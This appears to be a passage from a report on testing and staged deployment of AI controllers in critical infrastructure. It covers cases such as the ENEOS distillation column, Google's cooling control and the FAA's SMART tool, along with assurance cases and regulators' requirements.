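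The plans often cut the loading of congested lines by a calculated 10% to 20%. Operators cannot measure the reduction directly because they see the loading either with a plan or without it, not both. Because day-ahead forecasts usually contain errors, Viebahn and colleagues propose rechecking plans afterwards against real-time measurements. This would correct the supply and demand figures, but a model would still have to estimate the effect of any plan that operators had not used.

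A more recent TenneT study, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), used operational data from the Dutch grid to find every best trade-off between line loading and switching effort within set limits. For one highly congested day, the exact search took less than three minutes, not counting the power flow calculations. It found simple plans without overloads that an approximate search had missed, so replay can at least show whether a tool overlooks better options. But the calculation uses a simplified model of power flow, so a plan that passes it may still fail on voltage, stability or the behaviour of protection equipment.

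Bluebird's plan goes further, because the agent would control simulated aircraft in a closed loop while people controlled the real ones. Aerospace America reported that the agent would receive live flight data over a one-way connection, and that the team would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. In preparatory trials with recorded flights, an agent controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet while human controllers handled the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results promising. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that the ability to handle live one-way data was still in development. The "live trial" Cannon mentions in the CANSO interview was the training-college exam.

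Even with live data, much of such a trial would be a simulation. Once the agent takes over an aircraft, the twin simulates its flight until it leaves the airspace. If the agent turns an aircraft by 10 degrees and the human controller does not, the live feed no longer describes the aircraft the agent is controlling. At 450 knots, the simulated aircraft will be about 13 nautical miles off the real one's track after ten minutes.

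Comparing the agent's simulated flights directly with the real ones would therefore mix the agent's decisions with the twin's errors. If the agent's aircraft used 3% less fuel than the real ones, the twin might be underestimating fuel use by 3%. The twin can also simulate aircraft that follow the human controllers' recorded instructions. Comparing the agent's results with those from that simulation would remove errors that affect both equally, but not errors that arise only in situations the agent creates.

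## Staged deployment in operating systems

Shadow operation cannot show how a component affects the plant, so the operator eventually has to let the component act. Staged deployment gives the component little authority at first, which limits the harm if it acts badly.

### Four stages and their conditions

Operators divide the process differently, but most deployments include some version of these four stages.

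| Stage | What the component does | Condition for advancing | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Offers forecasts or suggestions that staff may use or ignore | Staff judge the advice sound in varied conditions and can explain the bad suggestions | Staff stop using it |
| Operator approval | Proposes an exact action, which takes effect only if a person accepts it | Rejections are rare and understood, and the plant responds as predicted | Staff reject the proposals |
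| Bounded automatic control | Acts alone within narrow limits | A set amount of operation without a breach, including difficult conditions, and successful drills of the return | A switch to the old controller |
| Wider control | Acts within wider limits, or on more equipment or sites | The same evidence again for each extension | The same switch, tested at each site |

Operator approval gives the first evidence of how the plant responds to the component, but only for the actions that operators accept. If a component makes a proposal every 15 minutes and operators reject 2% of them, they block about two actions a day that the component would carry out under automatic control. Before switching to automatic control, operators should find out what the rejected proposals would have done, or set limits that block them.

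A high acceptance rate may also mean that staff have stopped checking the proposals. Supervisors can test for this by occasionally inserting an obviously bad one that the software will block even if someone accepts it.

The operator should set the condition for passing a stage before it begins and decide how many attempts to allow. A component with an even chance of failing each month-long trial has an 88% chance of passing at least one of three. A period of time is a weak condition by itself, because a mild month may contain no difficult situations. A better condition would be one such as 30 days of operation that include three nights below freezing and two start-ups of the neighbouring unit. The plan also needs a condition for moving back a stage, such as two breaches that nobody can explain.

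### Limits on outputs and the return to the old controller

The usual way to limit a controller is to put simple software between it and the equipment. If a valve normally stands 50% open, the software might keep it between 45% and 55% and let it move by no more than one percentage point a minute, whatever the controller outputs.

How tight the limits should be depends on how quickly the old controller or a person can take over. If a tank can hold M more litres before it overflows, and the limits allow a net inflow of at most q litres a minute, the time available is:

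t = M / q

With 600 litres to spare and a limit of 10 litres a minute, staff have an hour to respond. If the operator widens the limit to 50 litres a minute, they have 12 minutes. A crew that needs 15 minutes to notice the problem and take over is safe in the first case but not in the second. The operator therefore has to check again that the crew can take over in time whenever the limits widen, even if the component has never made a mistake.

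Limits on each valve can also miss dangerous combinations. An inlet valve at the top of its range and an outlet valve at the bottom may both be within limits while the tank fills. A separate limit on the tank level would catch this.

Switching from the AI component back to the old controller can itself disturb the process. Many conventional controllers keep a running total of past differences between a measurement and its target, and use it to decide how far to move a valve. If the total keeps growing while the AI component controls the valve, the old controller may move the valve abruptly when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller track the valve's actual position.

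They should then test switching back from the states the AI component reaches, because a switch that works when the tank is half full may fail when the tank is nearly full.

### The ENEOS butadiene column

A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, is one of the best-documented cases of a learned model controlling a chemical process directly. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR Corporation until April 2022, when that part of the business became ENEOS Materials. All the public accounts come from the operator and Yokogawa, which supplied the AI. Yokogawa also sponsored the most recent account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at a Yokogawa conference.

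The column had to hold its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce steam use. Conventional control had not achieved both, and operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Sakura said the team chose a task like this and left alone the loops that conventional control already handled well.

Yokogawa's algorithm uses reinforcement learning, and the company had already tried it on a water-tank training rig and a simulated chemical plant. The project with JSR started in August 2020. According to Yokogawa (2022), the team built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the model in it. Engineers then checked the model against past operating data, including how it responded to past problems. They also ran it on live data to check whether control was stable, whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were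 satisfied with the instructions. Control Global reports that the engineers went back to training the model if they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit.

For the next six months, operators reviewed the model's recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This went further than shadow operation because the accepted settings changed how the column ran. The published accounts omit how many recommendations the operators rejected and what result the model had to achieve before the team gave it direct control.

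| Period | Who set the valves | What is public about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before direct control | Operators, using settings they accepted from the model | No figures |
| 17 January to 21 February 2022 | The model | 840 hours without a manual takeover or off-specification product |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | A revised model | Stable control through the seasons, with 40% less steam |
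| Up to 2026 | The model, in routine use | More than four years of use without model-related problems, according to Sakura |

The 35-day trial took place entirely in winter, with rain, snow and sudden temperature changes. Its 840 hours without a failure are only enough to support an upper limit of about one failure per 280 hours. The following year was a broader test because the outside temperature varied by about 40°C and the composition of the feedstock changed from day to day.

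Different models appear to have run during the 35 days and the four years of use. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that a new version "with even higher stability" began operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The company had revised it using data on how the first version behaved. But Yokogawa (2023) lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after the plant was modified during a shutdown. The first account is more specific about the date and the reason for the change, so I would treat the 35 days as evidence about an earlier version. Plant staff also said they were building another model, so more than one version may have run during the four years.

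Yokogawa's 40% saving is relative to the steam that operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level in the column, not to the whole plant's steam use. The company has not published the underlying measurements, so outsiders can't check how much of the difference came from weather, feedstock or changes made during the shutdown. Weather alone is unlikely to explain a saving this large over most of a year, but the exact figure comes only from the supplier.

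The AI model at ENEOS "was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Rule-based limits constrained its outputs. The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The team had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could stop it at any time.

During the 35 days, some operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff recalled this in Yokogawa's account and said that operators had since become comfortable with the AI. The calls suggest that six months of approving settings had not shown the operators everything the model would do by itself. They also show why staff need clear permission to stop a component without asking anyone.

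Before automatic control, a person adjusted two valves at this column every 15 minutes, so returning to manual control depends on people who can still do that. After four years of automatic control, some of the crew may never have done it, and the experienced ones will be out of practice. The public accounts contain no mention of drills. The plant's operator could schedule regular shifts of manual control, which would use some extra steam but keep the crew able to run the column by hand.

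### Google's cooling systems

Google also moved from advice to automatic control of data centre cooling, but without first training its AI in a simulator. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that broke operating limits. In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

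Operators then had to carry out the recommendations themselves, which took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 Google let the system act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains how it worked. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and looked for the settings that would use the least energy within the safety constraints. It discarded actions if its confidence in them was low. The system then checked its choice against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's own control system checked the instruction again before carrying it out.

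The second check ran in software at the site, so an error in the cloud alone could not cause an unsafe setting to reach the equipment. If communication failed or a person intervened, the site returned to its ordinary control rules.

Google kept the limits narrow and accepted smaller savings in return. Compared with the period before automatic control, the saving was about 12% when automatic control began and about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growing amount of data. That is plausible, but it also means that the model in the ninth month was different from the one Google first approved. As with ENEOS, the figures come from the company that built the system.

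*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments with the approach in buildings that Google did not run. The experiments, conducted with Trane, which makes cooling equipment and building controls, saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. These savings are smaller than those in Google's data centres, but the equipment and the previous controllers were different, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the algorithms.

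The researchers had no adequate simulator of either site, so they had to learn mainly from records made under the existing controllers. They list evaluating a controller before it goes live among their main difficulties, along with meeting the constraints. For example, a cooling plant has to keep its water within a set temperature range, and frequent switching wears out its chillers.

I think live experiments of this kind were reasonable because a slightly warm building harms nobody and the old controller can take over in minutes. The same argument would not hold for a reactor or a chlorine tank. Without a good simulator, safety depends more on narrow limits and a quick return to the old controller, so the method suits processes that respond slowly and recover easily.

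Live operation allows a direct comparison between the AI and the old controller. An operator can alternate the two every day or two, discard data from the first hours after each change while stored heat settles, and compare days with similar weather. If the AI ran only in a cool month and the old controller only in a warm one, the weather alone could account for most of the apparent saving. Alternating also rehearses the return to the old controller. Where handovers are risky, the operator would have to alternate less often.

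In 2022, Chervonyi and colleagues from the same research group published a simulator in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*. They combined physical equations with a simulation and compared the result with measurements from a large cooling system. Jim Gao, who worked on the data-centre project, co-founded Phaidra in 2019 to sell AI control for industrial facilities. Phaidra's customers cannot assume that Google's record applies to them, because their plants, limits and old controllers are different.

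### SMART in US airspace

The FAA recently expanded an AI planning tool much faster than its supplier had expected. The tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), predicts congestion and recommends routes and departure times. Air Space Intelligence developed it under a 12-year, $875 million contract that also covers a second system. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the tool is a planning layer, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

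SMART still only gives advice, which humans must approve. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes three steps between the software's output and a change to a flight. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to the national command centre, the command centre passes them to individual facilities, and local managers decide whether to use them. A bad recommendation is therefore more likely to cause delays or overload part of the airspace than to cause a collision directly.

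The FAA planned to use its AI-powered air traffic management system first in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Daleo in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Broderick, in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*, reported that its use would expand "as the process is validated". Three days before the launch, TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive as soon as next week* reported that the supplier aimed to roll out both systems over one to two years.

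The FAA's SMART tool went into use around Washington's airports on 21 September 2026. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the FAA then added the centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. On 10 November, 50 days after the launch, the agency announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic.

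Lawmakers had written to the FAA on 9 October, asking the agency to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards that SMART had to meet before nationwide use. If the evaluation began at launch, it would have run until 20 December, and the expansion would have come 40 days before it ended. Ryan notes that the November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026).

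The main public result is that SMART helped reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day. On average, each rerouted flight was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. The FAA has not said how many recommendations its staff rejected, how accurate the congestion forecasts were, or how it estimated what each flight would otherwise have done. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, that would only support the conclusion that fewer than about one reroute in 60 causes one.

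A small trial also provides little evidence of what happens when many flights follow the advice. One aircraft can save ten minutes by taking a shorter route through uncrowded airspace, but 50 aircraft sent the same way could fill that airspace. The FAA may have tested this in simulation, but neither the fact sheet nor the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, contains test results.

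Air Space Intelligence's chief executive called the technology "commercially proven" because airlines already use it. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) presents Alaska Airlines, which operates about 1,500 flights a day, as an example of how the FAA's plan might work. The airline's experience is useful evidence about the software's reliability and how dispatchers work with it, but an airline plans only its own flights, while the FAA has to manage the combined effect of everyone's.

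### Operation Blue Skies

The Operation Blue Skies trials have stricter limits on when and where they run. They are meant to reduce contrails, the thin clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air and trap heat. Google's AI will forecast where contrails are likely, and controllers will ask some flights to change height to avoid those areas. The trials cover Shanwick, the eastern half of the North Atlantic corridor, which NATS manages.

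In earlier work, Contrails.org first simulated contrail avoidance in commercial flight-planning systems and then tested it on individual flights, according to its *Operation Blue Skies*. Google's announcement, also titled *Operation Blue Skies* (Hodgson and Langermann, 2026), mentions work with American Airlines and with a European control centre.

Staff do not always follow such advice. Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* reports that a trial with Cathay Pacific targeted more than 100 flights and that more than 80 followed the suggested routes. To measure what a forecast achieves in practice, researchers have to include the flights that did not follow the suggested routes, because those may be the flights for which avoidance was hardest.

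| Feature of the trials | Limit |
|---|---|
| Season | Two winters, 2026–27 and 2027–28, about four months each |
| Test days | About 20 to 40 each winter, in periods of lower traffic |
| Change of height | Up to 2,000 feet |
| Flights in the airspace during trial hours | About 10,000 a year |
| Share of flights moved | 1% to 5% |

*The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths* (McDermott, 2026) gives the limits on height and the share of flights. These limits imply about 100 to 500 changes of height each winter. Paul Hodgson, Google's technical lead, said that would be enough to show a statistically significant reduction in contrails across the airspace. It would be far too few to show that a rare safety problem is very unlikely, since even 500 changes without an incident would support an upper bound of only about 1 in 170 on the chance of an incident per change.

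Controllers will make the changes through their normal procedures and can keep aircraft apart as they usually do, so the trials do not have to establish safety on their own. NATS is also responsible for a safety assessment and for training the controllers. The public announcements describe these tasks but do not include the assessment. They came out before the first winter, so they give the design of the trials but no results.

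The partners chose winter because contrails over the North Atlantic cause the most warming then. Successful trials would not show how the method performs in summer weather, or in busy hours when other aircraft already occupy the altitudes that controllers want to use. A later stage would have to test both before contrail avoidance became routine.

One strength of the plan is that Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge, which did not make the forecasts, will independently verify the effect on the climate. Neither ENEOS nor Google's cooling project has published a comparable outside check.

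### The CrowdStrike outage

An update can skip these stages even when the original product went through them. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they depended on. The cause was a programming error that didn't involve AI, but AI vendors can send new models to many sites in the same way.

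CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the error to a new detection feature that expected 21 inputs, when the code that supplied them provided only 20. Earlier tests and updates did not reveal the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never needed to read it. The July update required a specific value, so the software tried to read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

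Customers could already delay new versions of CrowdStrike's Falcon program and try them on a few machines first. That control did not cover the frequent small updates that defined what the program looked for, and CrowdStrike sent the faulty update to everyone at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The company later introduced staged releases for such updates and gave customers more control over when they receive them. The vendor of an AI component would leave an equivalent gap if it staged changes to its software but replaced the model, the prompt or the alarm thresholds everywhere on the same day.

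A small first batch would almost certainly have revealed this fault, because it crashed nearly every machine that loaded the update. But a batch of 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects one machine in 10,000 during the observation period. A model that fails only in freezing weather would pass a summer release at every site. The first batch therefore has to include varied sites and run long enough to meet the conditions that matter, which may take months for a component that controls a plant.

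Withdrawing the CrowdStrike update protected machines that had not yet loaded it, but did little for those that had crashed. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97% of the affected Windows systems were back online. An operator should therefore test switching back to the old controller with the AI component's computer turned off, because a switch that relies on that computer may fail in the same incident.

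## Combining the evidence: assurance cases and regulators' requirements

Before each step of a staged deployment, someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies taking that step. By then an operator may have simulator runs, testbed results and a record from shadow operation, each of which helps to answer a different question. An assurance case sets out how these results support one claim, so that others can check the reasoning.

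An assurance case starts with the main claim and the context in which it should hold. Keane and colleagues follow this pattern for the Bluebird twin. They then divide the argument into strands, each with narrower claims and supporting evidence, and record the assumptions behind a claim and the reasons for choices such as a pass mark. Writing down the assumptions is especially useful because a correct test result can still fail to support the claim if an assumption is false.

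### A short assurance case for a pump controller

Suppose a waterworks wants a learned controller to set the speed of a pump that fills a storage tank. The main claim is that the chance of an overflow during a 30-day winter trial is below 3%. The context is one pump, one tank and one frozen version of the model. Three narrower claims support the main one.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
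| The controller's choices keep the water level within limits | 3,000 simulated days without an overflow | The simulator is accurate at every pump speed the controller uses |
| The controller and pump respond in time | 300 testbed runs, all within two seconds | The site has the same software and settings as the testbed |
| The controller copes with the plant's own data | 90 days of shadow operation without a late or out-of-range command | The data during the trial will be similar |

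The 3,000 simulated days support a limit of about 1 in 1,000 per day, or 3% over 30 days. But the main claim needs all three strands of evidence, since a correct command that arrives too late could still let the tank overflow.

The shadow log also helps check the first assumption. Suppose operators have always run the pump at 40% to 80% of full speed, so the simulator has been validated only for that range. If the controller commanded 90% on 12 of the 90 days, the simulated days probably include speeds outside that range too, which leaves a gap in the assurance case even though every test passed.

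The operator could run the pump at 90% for a few hours during a test window and compare the results with the simulator's. Alternatively, it could cap the speed at 80% and repeat the simulations with the cap in place.

### The weakest-evidence rule

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for judging such a case: a claim about deployment can be no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence. They grade evidence as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong on 15 dimensions, including timing, network realism and how well a test reproduces the plant's physical response. Let Rel(D) be the set of dimensions that claim D cannot do without, and e(d) the grade on dimension d. The highest grade the claim can receive is:

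L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D)

A dimension belongs in the set if a failure there alone would defeat the argument. A Strong grade requires documented measurements that others can review. A dimension with too little public evidence to grade counts as Absent.

In the pump example, the evidence on timing may be Strong, but the evidence on how the plant responds at 90% speed is Weak at best, so the whole claim is Weak. A few hours of measurements at 90% speed might change that rating, but another million simulated days would not.

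In their industrial-control example, Singh and colleagues assess the claim that an attack detector that does well on the SWaT water-treatment testbed will protect another water plant. They grade the testbed Strong for recording what happened, for containing the attacks and for network realism. They grade two other dimensions Weak, because the attacks staged on SWaT may not resemble those the other plant would face, and nothing shows that the detector would work on a different process. The claim is therefore Weak too.

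They suggest narrowing the claim to how the detector behaved on the recorded plant and attacks. The claim then doesn't have to hold for other plants, but it still depends on good measurements and labels. SWaT labels some lasting after-effects of attacks as normal, so even the narrower claim may not deserve a Strong grade.

The example works through a judgement and includes no new experiment. Singh and colleagues also graded common families of test environment on how well they support the deployment claims people might base on them. No family was graded Strong for sensing, the plant's physical response or transfer from simulation to reality.

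The rule's result depends heavily on which dimensions the assessor counts as necessary. Exaggerating a grade that is not the lowest has no effect, but leaving out the weakest dimension raises the result. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice, based on the hazards and any applicable standards, and say that nobody may drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. An operator should ask a vendor which dimensions it left out as well as which it graded.

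### Can weak pieces of evidence support each other?

Several independent pieces of evidence can be stronger together than any one of them. Suppose half of all candidate controllers are unsafe, and a test passes every safe one but also 30% of the unsafe ones. If a controller passes one such test, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 50% to 23%. If it passes three independent tests of this kind, the chance falls to 2.6%. Judging the evidence only by the weakest test would ignore this improvement.

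The objection is correct only when the tests address the same question. An assessor can then combine them into a better grade for that dimension before applying the rule. Timing tests, for example, cannot show how the tank fills at an untried pump speed, however many are run.

Independence is also hard to establish. If there is a 10% chance that all three tests share a flaw that lets every unsafe controller pass, the final figure rises from 2.6% to 11%. Three tests that use the same simulator could easily share such a flaw.

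In another respect, the rule is too generous. If a claim needs five independent things to be true and each is 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is 59%. Singh and colleagues accept that the rule gives only an upper limit, not a probability of safety. It is more useful to an operator for choosing what to test next than for deciding when to stop testing.

### Letting a separate safety system carry the claim

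An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what the AI can do. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US suggest using conventional systems to limit an AI component's inputs and outputs. Trust can then depend on the wider system instead of the component.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and Environment Agency reached a stricter conclusion in a 2023 pilot project, described in *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. They advise designers to assume a failure probability of 1 for any AI whose failure could have significant consequences, so the rest of the system has to keep the plant safe.

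For the pump, the separate system could be a float switch that cuts the power when the tank is 95% full. It has one simple job, and engineers can test it by lifting the float. Suppose they show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the switch also locks the AI out after the first trip, the AI can trigger it only once during the trial. The chance that the AI causes an overflow during the trial is then below 1 in 1,000, whether or not the simulator is accurate. This is about 30 times lower than the limit from the simulations.

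The lockout matters because, without it, a controller that began to overfill the tank every day would cause an overflow about once every three years, even with a switch that fails only once in 1,000 demands.

The switch needs its own evidence. Singh and colleagues would require proof that its trip point is right, that it acts in time and that it can stop the pump. It must also be independent of the AI, with its own way of sensing the level. The interlocks on ENEOS's butadiene column would have to meet the same conditions before a safety claim could rely on them.

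The separate protection can sometimes be purely physical. The 2023 pilot considered a robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. The pilot's participants concluded that the most important change would be to use a container strong enough to withstand any force the robot arm could exert in a fault. The assurance case would then depend much less on how well the AI controlled the arm.

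This approach requires a safe state and a danger that a simple device can detect. Stopping the pump prevents an overflow but could eventually leave customers without water, so the tank would also need protection against a low level. Air traffic control has no equivalent safe state, because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

### When the AI advises people

A separate safety system helps least when the AI affects the plant through people's decisions. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposed AI system for inspecting X-ray images of welds. A radiographer would review every image the AI flagged as showing an unacceptable defect, but only a sample of the images it cleared.

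The AI's target is to detect 90% of serious defects, shown at 95% confidence. By the formula for tests without failure, showing this takes 29 defective welds with no misses. But if 100 of 10,000 images contained serious defects, an AI that just met the target would miss 10. If the radiographer checked a random 5% of the cleared images, the sample would contain an average of 0.5 missed defects. No safety switch trips when a cracked weld passes inspection, so safety depends on later layers of protection.

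The developers also trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so the tests cannot show how often the system would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

Having a person check every recommendation does not fully solve the problem. The three nuclear regulators warn that people may come to trust a system that usually works and stop being an effective backup. If an AI gives bad advice in 1 case in 100 and the reviewer catches nine errors out of ten, bad advice gets through in 1 case in 1,000. If the reviewer catches only two in ten after a year of mostly good advice, it gets through in 1 case in 125, although the AI has not changed. An organisation that counts human review as a safeguard should test it with people who have already used the AI for months.

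Harm can also build up through advice that looks harmless. In an example from the three regulators, an AI recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor shuts down more often, and the protection system has to work more often than its designers intended.

### What nuclear regulators have said

The 2024 paper sets out principles, and the regulators state that it is neither guidance nor a set of requirements. It sorts AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement. The hardest uses are those where a failure would be serious and there is too little time to check the output. In these cases, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must be able to cope when it fails.

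The paper argues that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety, and that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

The second statement is too strong if taken literally, because enough representative, independent tests of a frozen model support an upper limit on its failure probability. The regulators' caution makes sense because plant tests are seldom representative and models often change. ONR's own 2026 project discussed a numerical target, the 90% detection rate for weld defects, which is low enough for a reasonable number of tests to support.

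Both UK projects were regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies discuss how a proposed use might meet the rules before anyone applies for permission. Participants examined arguments rather than running the AI on a plant, and neither project produced a formal regulatory position.

For the 2023 pilot, the consultancy Adelard wrote a mock assurance case with three main parts: the requirements are right, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. By this standard, the pump case above is incomplete. It omits the risk that the tank runs dry, and it would need an argument that the controller will still meet its requirements as sensors age before the controller could stay in service.

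ONR and the Environment Agency also reported several practical conclusions from the pilot:

- Operators should introduce AI in phases, and start with an advisory role or with equipment that has no safety significance.
- Developers should lock the algorithm and control any changes. A model that keeps learning in service is unlikely to be justifiable for safe operation.
- Some tests that normally take place at the factory may have to move to the site, because lighting or temperature can change how the AI performs.
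- When a model moves to a new phase of operation, its earlier training data should count as inadequate until someone shows otherwise.

The second sandbox ran for seven months and involved more than 20 people from ten organisations (ONR, 2026). It found no fundamental reason the proposed uses would conflict with existing rules, but left the question of their safety to the detailed design stage. One proposal was to sort radioactive waste with an AI that currently detects about 80% of the relevant items. The manual process it would replace has never put waste in the wrong category. A separate radiation detector would check only the items the AI picks out, so the safety case would also have to cover the items the AI misses.

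ONR expects operators to begin with strict controls where the AI's reliability is uncertain and to relax them only as experience shows they are unnecessary. According to ONR's summary of research it commissioned, researchers have not found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but they think many uses are possible alongside conventional technology. In 2024, ONR reported that no AI was yet performing critical safety or security functions in the UK's civil nuclear sector.

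### Japan's guidelines for chemical plants

Japan has the most detailed procedure of those described here. A council of three ministries issued the second edition of its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) for petroleum and chemical plants. One plant owner had told the council that, without a way to assess reliability, it could trust AI only with unimportant equipment, which might not need inspecting anyway.

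The procedure has three layers. The company first states what the whole system must achieve, then what the learned component must contribute, and finally how good the data, model and operating methods must be. It grades the component separately for risk avoidance and for productivity, and these grades determine how strict the requirements in the last layer are.

In the guidelines' example, a model looks for early signs of trouble that would become obvious between 20 minutes and a few days later. The model should miss as few faults as possible, warn early enough for staff to act and avoid wasting their time with alarms. The guidelines assign the model a low level for risk avoidance, so its data only has to meet the lowest of three quality levels. At that level, the data must cover normal operation thoroughly but need not cover abnormal conditions. A company could meet this requirement and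 still have little evidence of how many faults the model catches.

*Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a summary from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, distinguishes two kinds of protection. One monitors and corrects the AI's output. The other keeps the plant safe independently of the AI's inputs, processing and output, as the float switch does. The revision also explains how the method fits with established hazard studies, so a plant does not need a separate safety process for AI.

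Companies have tried the procedure on real projects. In 2021, the agency published seven worked examples. Yokogawa and JSR, the companies that began the butadiene project, contributed one on optimising plant operation.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is legally binding, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include chemical plants or air traffic control, but other EU safety laws apply to them.

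The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Whether the pump controller qualifies is less clear, because its main function is to move water. A vendor might argue that the separate float switch keeps a controller failure from endangering anyone.

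Under the EU AI Act, vendors of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep records and design for human oversight. They must also test against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, but the Act lets them choose the values. For critical infrastructure, vendors can assess their own compliance without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a continuously learning system do not count if the vendor specified them in the original assessment, so vendors have a reason to plan retraining before that assessment.

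These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. On that timetable, they do not yet bind vendors as of December 2026. The same agreement moved the deadline for each country to have an AI regulatory sandbox from August 2026 to August 2027. Operators should confirm both dates in the current text of the Act.

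In a sandbox under the Act, an authority supervises a company as it develops or tests a system according to an agreed plan. The company then receives a report that can support its compliance assessment. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act but remains liable for any damage. Singh and colleagues warn against treating participation as technical validation.

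Article 60 allows tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Its main conditions for a plant are:

- The vendor submits a test plan, and the national authority approves it. In countries whose law allows tacit approval, 30 days without a reply counts as approval.
- The vendor registers the test.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The vendor can extend it by up to another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
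- Qualified people oversee the test.
- People can effectively reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

If a serious incident occurs, the vendor has to report it and reduce the risk immediately, or else suspend the test.

Six months of continuous operation without a failure would only support a claim that the system fails, on average, no more than about once every two months. An Article 60 test can therefore reveal common problems and, if extended, cover all four seasons, but it cannot show the reliability that a safety function needs.

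Shadow operation easily meets the condition on reversibility. Direct control meets it less easily, because staff can reset a pump's speed but cannot undo a chlorine spill. A cautious reading of the condition would allow direct control only where a separate system stops a bad command before it causes lasting harm.

### NIST's planned profile

In the United States, NIST published a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile would adapt NIST's general, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to the needs of infrastructure operators. The note describes planned work and sets no test requirements, so operators can't take a required number of test runs or a pass mark from it for an assurance case.
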